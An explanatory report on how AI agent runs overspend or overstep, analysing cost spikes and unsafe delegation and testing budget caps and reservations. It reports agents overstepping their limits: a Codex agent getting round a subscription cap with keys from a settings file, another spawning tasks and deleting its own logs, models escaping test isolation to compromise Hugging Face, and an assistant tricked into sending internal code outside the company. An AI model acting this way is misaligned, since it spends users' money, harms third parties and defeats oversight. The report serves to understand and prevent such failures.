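The symbol ⊆ means "all contained in", and ∩ means "those in both". Unlike money, a permission isn't used up when an agent passes it on. If a parent that can delete customer records gives all its permissions to 155 descendants, 156 agents can delete customer records.

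Following both rules doesn't guarantee that a child does what the user wanted. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old test accounts but to ask before deleting anything. The parent tells a child to "delete test accounts older than a year" and leaves out the condition. The child has a suitable permission and follows its instructions exactly, but it deletes accounts without the user's approval. An investigator who compares the child's actions only with its instructions would find nothing wrong, so the actions have to be compared with the user's original request too.

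The more agents a run has, the more likely it is that at least one will overstep. OpenAI reports that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user didn't ask for, though the rates remain low. If one agent in 1,000 did something harmful outside its run, and the agents were independent, a run with 156 agents would have about a 14 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶) of including at least one that did. Agents that share a faulty instruction aren't independent, so they may all behave well or all make the same mistake.

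### What to look for in the record

A turn-by-turn record contains most of the evidence for the three questions, but for each one the operator has to compare a different part of the record with different information from outside it.

| Question | Facts to compare | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the run spend? | The cost of all the agents and everything they bought, against the median for the task | Repair whatever caused the extra turns, agents or purchases |
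| Who received what? | Each agent's credentials, budget and supervision, against what its part of the work needed | Withdraw the excess and give out narrower permissions |
| What did it change? | Every call that changed something outside the run, against the original request and any approvals | Undo the change, tell the people affected, and require approval for such calls |

Each remedy addresses a different problem. A $5 limit would not have prevented the deletion of the home folders, and a backup would not have restored the allowance lost in the 25,000-call session. Narrow permissions would not have prevented the empty searches in the contract run or their cost, because the agent was supposed to be able to search.

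Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security company, advises security teams to record the order in which agents use their tools and to watch for sudden changes in token use. An odd sequence, such as a database query followed immediately by a call to an outside service, can point to a runaway action, and a jump in tokens can point to a cost spike. But ordinary monitoring like this doesn't show who gave the agent access to the database or why. To find out, the operator needs the permission settings as they were when the run started, because someone may have changed them since.

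If an agent may have changed something outside the run, it makes sense to deal with that before the token bill. Stopping the agent usually stops its token spending, but a wrong ledger entry can keep causing errors, and a rented server keeps incurring charges until somebody deletes it.

### The accounting agent

Mandiant's latest report on AI risk describes an accounting agent that went into a loop with no attacker involved. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), the agent made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to another program or service) in under an hour, which led to about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

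Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, attributes further details to the same report. A financial company had set the agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the problem. It could read from and write to the company's billing databases. None of these details appear in Help Net Security's article, so Churchill's summary is the source for them here.

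This was almost certainly a cost spike. Neither account gives a normal cost for the task, but $50,000 in an hour is more than Steinberger's roughly 100 agents cost on an average day.

The figures work out to more than four calls a second at about $3.33 per call, which also suggests that this was not one agent taking ordinary turns. An agent that waits for each reply before choosing its next step could hardly work that fast, and $3.33 would buy more than 800,000 tokens of new input at the Opus 5.5 price. The agent may have made many calls in parallel, or most of the calls may have gone to some other paid service. A record of the calls would show what happened, which matters because a faulty retry in a tool needs a different fix from a model that keeps choosing the same step.

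If Churchill is right about the access, the delegation was unsafe too. An agent that finds and corrects discrepancies needs permission to read the accounts and, at most, to propose changes that a person or a second program can check before applying them.

Whether there was also a runaway action depends on how the loop disrupted the transactions. The agent may have written bad data into the billing system, or sent so many requests that the system couldn't serve anyone else. Both would be harmful effects that nobody asked for, but they call for different protection. Removing write access would prevent the bad data but not the overload. Limiting calls per minute would prevent the overload, but the agent could still corrupt a ledger with one call.

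Churchill recommends a spending limit that the program checks before every paid call, and permissions that let the agent only propose corrections. With those permissions alone, Churchill notes, the loop would still have wasted some calls but could not have altered live data.

### The agent that tried to scan DN42

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise internet routing techniques. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a participant's account of what happened after an agent asked to join the network on 9 May 2026. The agent wrote that its user, JertLinc, wanted it to "get fully connected in order to create an index of the network", and that it had a week to finish before its key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, expired. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received an AWS bill for $6,531.30.

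Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that the agent rented five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. When the setup failed with errors, the agent repeatedly reran all of it, creating duplicate servers each time. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Cross mistakes Lan Tian for the operator, so details found only in this article need some caution.

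The duplicates are consistent with the size of the bill. Five servers running for 24 hours make 120 server-hours, so without duplicates each server-hour would have cost about $54, far more than such a machine normally costs to rent. Network traffic may account for some of the rest, since Lan Tian says DN42's participants deliberately wasted the agent's AWS traffic.

The cost spike here came from what the agent bought, not from its model calls. A monitor that counts only tokens could have classed the run as normal while the servers ran up thousands of dollars in charges. This is why the cost in the table above includes everything the agents buy. Switching off the agent would not have been enough, because the charges for the servers would have continued.

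The delegation was unsafe by almost any definition. The operator gave the agent a key that could rent large servers, apparently with no spending limit and nobody to approve the purchases. A key restricted to one small server would have been enough for the job and would have blocked the oversized and duplicate servers. It is less clear whether renting the servers or scanning the network was also a runaway action, because that depends on what the operator's request allowed.

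### Two Codex cases

The case with the largest bill has the weakest evidence, and there appears to be no first-hand account of it. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, writes that on 10 July 2026 a user asked Codex to check a user interface. The agent reportedly started 826 child tasks, switched to a more powerful model without permission, extended the work to security and release tasks, and deleted most of its own logs. Cross gives an estimated cost of $78,000.

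The numbers in the article are also hard to reconcile. It attributes 147.9 billion tokens to 104 of the 826 tasks. Steinberger's dashboard showed 603 billion tokens for $1.305 million, an average of $2.16 per million. At that rate, the 104 tasks would have cost about $320,000, four times the estimate for the entire run. Perhaps nearly all the tokens were cheap cache reads, or the counters included the same tokens several times. Outsiders can't tell without a bill or a record, so the case can't be used to test the distinction.

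*My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user's post on OpenAI's community forum, is a first-hand account of a smaller Codex case. The agent had been told to keep going until it was done. When it reached the user's subscription limit, it wrote a program that called models through OpenAI's pay-per-use service instead. The keys for that service were in a settings file the agent could read.

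The user writes that OpenAI's billing export for 19 July shows 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453, with three automatic charges to the user's card. The program could also switch to Google's Gemini, and both companies charged for its calls. OpenAI's bill for the month was $812.47, although the user had set a $600 spending limit.

Codex's request log contained none of these calls, because they came from separate programs the agent had started. The user found them on the billing page. Anyone who added up the run's cost from Codex's log alone would have concluded that spending stopped when the subscription ran out.

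This was a cost spike for someone who expected to pay a fixed subscription. The user also says the delegation was weak because the agent had an open-ended goal and could read keys to a paid account. Keeping the keys out of the agent's reach would have prevented the charges. The user warns that the same setup would produce the same result for anyone, but a single session can't show how often that would happen.

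### The Hugging Face incident

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

This incident was a runaway action regardless of its cost. The affected systems included another company's, and OpenAI states that the models' actions conflicted with the goals of their assigned tasks. OpenAI had reason to play the incident down, so its admission is fairly strong evidence.

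*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also describes what the agents did as a hack of Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the investigation. Their account isn't fully independent of OpenAI, because they worked on its premises and it could redact their report.

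Whether the delegation was unsafe is harder to judge. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards, which may be necessary to find out how capable a model is at hacking. How much authority the models can safely be given also depends on how well the test is isolated. The isolation failed, so it was too weak for these models, but that alone doesn't show whether OpenAI should have known beforehand.

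An incident like this also needs a much deeper investigation than a surprising bill, such as one from a contract search that took 120 turns. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. It also wants them to find out whether the models' training encouraged the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

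### When nobody clearly gave or refused permission

Many requests don't make clear whether they cover a particular action. In the pay-per-use case, one could reasonably argue that the agent had permission, because the user had told it to keep going until the work was done and it could read the keys. Stopping to ask might have delayed the work for hours, which an instruction to keep going is meant to avoid.

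The argument against is stronger. The subscription had a limit, and the agent got around it by spending money on a different account. An instruction to be persistent is about effort and doesn't settle whose money to use. A specific limit should normally outweigh a general instruction, because the person who set the limit had considered that exact question. The user also seems very unlikely to have agreed to the charges if asked. Still, the agent's choice was not absurd, because people usually store keys in a project's settings file so that programs in that project can use them.

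The DN42 request raises a similar problem. Indexing a network involves some scanning, and a person who hands over an AWS key presumably expects the agent to rent something, but this person didn't specify how much. One could call the five large servers a runaway action, or a permitted action carried out at absurd expense. The label matters less here because the operator has to delete the servers and restrict the key either way.

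JertLinc could authorise the agent to attempt a scan but could not consent for the other people on the network. *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42* (2026), a bilingual copy of Lan Tian's post, describes the network's customs for scanning. Scans are fairly common there, and many participants don't object, but whoever runs one normally announces it on the mailing list, lets people opt out and keeps to a reasonable rate.

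Cross writes that the agent joined the network's chat to collect opt-out requests, which counts in its favour. Cross also writes that it planned to scan at 20 gigabits a second, which seems unreasonable on a hobby network. According to Cross, heavy scanning traffic reached the network, but Lan Tian says in the title only that the agent was trying to scan it. If the agent never scanned anything, it planned a runaway action but didn't carry it out.

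A complete record could settle the smaller question of whether the agent had permission to propose a change to DN42's git repository (a shared store of files). The agent first told DN42's administrators that it could not write code in a git repository without its user's explicit permission, and they told it to ask. It later submitted a proposed change. If JertLinc had given permission in between, the agent acted correctly. If not, this was a runaway action, although it cost almost nothing and harmed nobody.

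An agent can also receive permission from somebody who has no right to give it. In a Mandiant security test described by Help Net Security, testers persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised exercise. They gave it access to an outside code repository they controlled, and the assistant copied sensitive internal code there. The company's settings allowed every step because the repository's hosting site was on the approved list.

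In the assistant's record, this run would look like a cheap, successful task done as instructed. How to classify it depends on who gave the instructions and whether that person had the authority to approve sending the code outside the company. An investigator can't determine this from a record that shows only that the action was approved. The record must also include who approved it and exactly what they approved.

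## Limits that stop a run, and what they miss

On an ordinary run the model decides when to stop, so an operator who wants a firm limit has to build it into the program around the model. A turn cap counts turns and ends the run at a maximum. A check after each call adds up what the calls have cost and refuses the next one once the total reaches the budget. A reservation acts earlier. It works out the most the next call could cost, and allows the call only if

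spent so far + maximum cost of the next call ≤ budget

The operator can also have the program alert a person when spending passes a set level. The run continues until that person stops it, so an alert alone doesn't limit spending.

### One loop under four limits

Suppose the 120-turn run from the first worked example is a loop, and the operator wants to spend at most $2 on it. Sixty turns cost about $2, so the turn cap is 60. The reservation assumes the cache has expired and the model will write its full allowance of 4,000 tokens. Each turn takes ten seconds, and a person responds ten minutes after the alert. In the last column, a changing timestamp at the top of the instructions stops the cache from working.

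| Mechanism | What it counts | Working cache | Broken cache |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cap of 60 turns | Turns | $2.04 (60 turns) | $21.30 (60 turns) |
| Check after each call | Money already spent | $2.04 (60 turns) | $2.16 (16 turns) |
| Reservation before each call | Money spent plus the most the next call could cost | $1.45 (46 turns) | $1.75 (14 turns) |
| Alert at $2 | Money already spent | $5.49 (120 turns) | $33.06 (76 turns) |

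The turn cap holds spending near $2 only while a turn costs what the operator expected. The check after each call overshoots the limit by part of the last call's cost, which here means 4 cents with a working cache and 16 cents with a broken one. The overshoot could be several dollars with a very large call, such as the 2-million-token one in Khan's catalogue. Only the reservation stays under $2 in both columns, but with a working cache it leaves 55 cents unspent.

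An alert is more useful if the run slows down while waiting for a person to respond. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends gradual throttling and approval requests instead of a plain shutdown. If the program had allowed one turn a minute after the alert, the run with a working cache would have cost $2.52 by the time the person arrived, instead of $5.49. Slowing it to less than one turn every five minutes would be counterproductive, because the cache entry would expire before each turn. AWS also warns that teams often detect a problem but have no instructions for handling that type of alert.

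### Khan's tests of the limits

In the June 2026 paper that catalogues the overruns, Khan tested these limits on a retry loop reconstructed from a real LangGraph failure, with a budget of $0.0054, about half a cent. Three frameworks ran the loop with turn or step caps at commonly cited settings. Two other setups checked the cost after each call, one inside LangGraph and one in LiteLLM, a program that forwards model calls to providers and tracks their cost. The last setup was Khan's own tool, written in Rust, which reserves money before each call.

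The table gives average spending as a percentage of the budget, usually over ten runs.

| Limit | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LangGraph, 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | no run finished |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Check after each call, in LangGraph | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| Check after each call, in LiteLLM | 105% | 168% | 113% |
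| Reservation before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The highest figure, 1,395 per cent, means that CrewAI spent 7.5 cents, about 14 times the budget. The iteration cap had no effect on those runs because they finished their task before reaching it. Khan didn't set the caps to match the budget, and a lower cap would have produced a smaller overrun, so the result doesn't show how far spending overshoots under a typical turn cap. It does show that the same cap can allow very different spending, since AutoGen's four turns cost 32 per cent of the budget with one model and 908 per cent with another.

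The checks ran after each call, so they let one excess call through and then refused the next. The percentages look large because the budget was only half a cent and a single call used a large part of it. With a budget of $2 and calls of 4 or 5 cents, the same fault would add about 2 per cent.

The reservation never exceeded the budget, but with Claude this was because it refused every call, so the agent did no work. Tests with larger budgets are more informative. With a budget of 2 cents on Claude Sonnet 4, the reservation stayed within the limit in all 30 runs, while each of the five alternatives exceeded it in all 30. Those runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's output. In another 160 runs, at four levels of randomness, the reservation never exceeded the budget and never refused a call it should have allowed.

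Khan wrote the tool, so the results should be treated with caution, but Khan also reports that a four-line Python counter did just as well with a single agent. The important step is reserving enough of the budget before the call. A version with a rougher estimate reserved too little and spent 168 per cent of the budget with Claude and 153 per cent with Llama.

### Several agents with one budget

A limit that works for one agent can fail when several share it. Khan gave three child agents a common budget of 60 thousandths of a cent. Each child made one call, which cost 23. In the unsynchronised version, a child checked the budget before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so all three made their calls and spent a total of 69.

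A lock fixes this by letting only one child at a time check the budget and reserve its share. Khan also tried dividing the budget among the children in advance. Both methods reserved 31 for each call, and Khan ran each version 30 times.

| Version | Budget | Children that made their call | Spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsynchronised | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared, with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
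| Divided in advance | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Divided in advance | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A second locked version, written in Rust and tested with a shorter prompt, also stayed within the budget every time. The 30 trials were again nearly identical, so they show how the fault works but not how often it occurs in real systems. The unsynchronised version is safe whenever the budget covers all three calls, so a developer who tested it with a large budget could miss the fault.

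The locked version also refused work that would have fit within the budget. Two calls would have used 46, but their reservations came to 62. If the refused children had waited for the first call to finish and return its unused 8, a second call could have run.

Microsoft found a related bug in its own test system, in which a research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate processes. Each agent counted its own spending from zero, so a $2 limit for the run allowed each agent to spend $2. The system passed every test. Microsoft fixed the bug by moving the count into one record that both agents read and update.

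### The price of a strict reservation

The program can't know the exact cost of a call in advance, so it has to reserve too much. Khan's default method estimates the input from the length of the text in bytes, adds a safety margin, and assumes the model will write as much as the call permits. It typically reserves four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean was 6.2 times but the median was only 2.5, so a minority of calls were overestimated far more than the rest.

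The program returns the unused part of each reservation after the call, so reserving too much affects a single agent only near the end of its budget. In one trial with a limit of 5 cents, Khan's tool completed 22 of 40 tasks, refused the other 18 and left almost a cent unspent. At the average cost of the completed tasks, the unspent money would have paid for about five more. Reserving too much affects parallel agents more, because their reservations overlap. If each call costs 10 cents but reserves 60, a budget of $2 allows three calls at once instead of twenty.

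A more accurate version, which adjusts its estimates to past calls, reserved a median of 2.1 times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens beforehand lowered that to between 1.0 and 1.1 times, but added roughly one to two seconds to each call. That delay hardly matters for an agent whose turns take ten seconds, but it would be a nuisance in a live conversation.

The estimate can be far too low when a model generates hidden reasoning, which the provider charges for but the user never sees. According to Khan, this reasoning can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible output, and the output limit on a call doesn't always cover it. A reply of 500 visible tokens with 25,000 tokens of hidden reasoning would cost about 50 cents in output at Opus 5.5 prices, but the reservation in the earlier example set aside only 8 cents for output. Khan recommends first limiting the reasoning with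 the provider's setting, then including that limit in the reservation.

The count of past spending can also be wrong, because it relies on the usage that the provider reports. Khan simulated a provider that reported half of the real cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 did, by an average of 138 per cent. Comparing the count with the actual bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23 per cent. Providers have little reason to understate their charges, but the count can also end up too low when a user cancels a reply halfway.

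### Stopping a run that was going well

Every cap sometimes ends a run that only needed more time. In Smékal's experiment, nearly all the runs that hit a 60-turn limit finished when the limit was doubled. Whether a cap is still worthwhile depends on how much of the work is kept when the run is stopped.

Suppose a 60-turn cap stops 20 runaway loops and 100 legitimate long runs among 10,000 runs. Each loop would otherwise have reached 120 turns, so stopping it saves $3.44, or $69 in total. If each legitimate run has to restart from the beginning, its first 60 turns are wasted, which costs $2.04 per run, or $204 in total. The cap then costs about three times as much as it saves, though it would save far more if the loops could otherwise run all weekend.

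If the program saves the history and the files, a run can resume at turn 61. Its cache has probably expired by then, so the program has to write 130,000 tokens to the cache again. That adds about 61 cents per run, or $61 for the hundred runs.

The saved state also has to record every change the run has made elsewhere, such as sending an email or renting a server, or the agent may repeat it. Stopping between turns is safest, because killing a tool during an update can leave the data only partly updated. In Microsoft's system, a halted run stays halted until an operator resumes it. The operator can use the record to decide whether to grant the run a further fixed amount of money.

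A run can also hit a cap after it has done its work. *RADAgent*, the system for processing DNA-sequencing data, allows 200 tool calls for each of its 16 steps. Over 16 runs of the pipeline, the agent reached that limit six times on a step whose output files were already complete. A separate program inspected the files and let the pipeline continue instead of repeating the step or stopping. However, the inspection is fairly shallow, and in a test it caught only 39 of 87 faults that the developers had planted.

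Dividing the work this way limits how much is lost when a run stops. Each step saves a named file for the next, so the pipeline can retry a failed step without repeating the earlier ones.

### Interventions short of stopping

An operator may be able to end a loop without ending the run, but this does not always solve the problem behind the loop. When RADAgent detects repeated identical tool calls, it tells the model to stop using tools and write its summary. This ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. The step then succeeded in 8 of those 12 cases and failed in 4. Three of the failures were in the step that assembles the DNA sequences into a catalogue, which failed every time it looped.

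Even if the fourteen cases were independent, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 60 and 96 per cent. They came from only six sessions with one model, so the uncertainty is larger. There was no comparison group, and some of the loops might have ended without the message. The developers' controlled test used a simulated model that they had programmed to stop when told. ToolPulse's similar warnings about exact repetition, described earlier, had less lasting success.

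When a run has spent about 80 per cent of its budget, Microsoft's system switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer with the information it already has. If the next call could cost more than the remaining budget, the system shortens the permitted output or halts the run. It also halts any run that has used up its budget. Switching models adds cost because the new model has to process the whole history without a cache.

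Microsoft reports that in 27 trials these measures cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the share of runs that finished within the budget from 67 to 96 per cent. Microsoft developed the measures and tested them on its own system. It compared them with having no controls, so a simple spending limit equal to the budget might have achieved part of the gain. The completion figure also counts a run as a failure if it finishes over budget, which favours any system that enforces a budget.

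Neither figure shows whether the answers were right, and Microsoft acknowledges that a cost limit can't determine that. In the contract run, telling the agent on turn 25 to answer from what it had would have saved $2.63, but the agent would still have given the wrong answer, "90 days".

### A balance that refills itself

A prepaid balance that refills automatically doesn't limit spending, though it can look like a cap. *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, looked at his phone during dinner and found that a weekend of coding with an agent had cost him $1,000. His prepaid balance refilled itself in steps of $1,000, and according to Mint, which retells the Fortune interview, his card was charged without further approval.

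A prepaid balance on its own is a real bound, because the provider refuses calls once the money is gone. With automatic refills, the most an account can lose is

opening balance + number of refills allowed × size of each refill

If nobody limits the number of refills, spending has no maximum. The $1,000 in Jenkins's settings determined only how often the provider charged him. Many of his employees have spending limits and must ask for approval when they reach them, but he had none.

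Jenkins blamed part of the spending on agents' mistakes and part on his own habit of chatting until the work drifted. His interview is the only source for this, and he published no record of the run, so it isn't clear how much of the $1,000 was waste.

Small refills are no safer. Albergotti's bill of almost $500 built up through nearly a hundred refills of $5, each of which could have alerted him if he had been watching. He now advises readers to limit automatic top-ups, which would make the balance a cap on spending again.

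A monthly limit on a company's account is closer to a real cap, but it is a poor way to stop a single run. Microsoft notes that such limits often act on a total known only after the run has finished. The user whose Codex agent switched to pay-per-use calls received a bill well above the monthly limit they had set. Even a limit that takes effect instantly lets a loop spend the whole month's budget on the first day, and then blocks every other run on the account.

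### Purchases and deletions

A token budget limits only the cost of model calls. In the worked example, $2 pays for about 60 turns, and the agent could delete a folder or rent a server during any of them. A token budget would not have prevented the DN42 agent's server bill or the home-folder deletions.

Purchases need a limit at the point of payment. Newcomer's *Early Optimism Reigns on Agentic Commerce + Personal Agents* reports that when Ilan Zerbib, the founder of the start-up Sapiom, asked his agent to help find a hotel in Tokyo, it booked three nights at a luxury property without his permission. The article also mentions the financial company OnePay, which has "spend pockets" that cap what an agent can do, and Browserbase, which is building a system that lets an agent log in to a website and look around but not buy.

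A spending cap would have blocked the hotel booking only if the price was above the limit, so an unwanted booking at a cheaper hotel would still have gone through. An agent that could search but not buy couldn't have booked anything, which is fine when the user asks it to find a hotel but not when the user asks it to reserve one.

When the agent needs to buy or delete things, a person can approve each action. The request should show exactly what will happen, including the price or the list of files, and the program should carry out only that. Approval takes time, and someone who receives 300 requests a day will probably stop reading them. Approval therefore works best for actions that are rare, expensive or hard to undo, while narrow permissions limit the others.

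Permissions also protect the spending limit, which works only if the agent cannot pay any other way. The Codex agent that could read the keys to a paid account had another way to pay.
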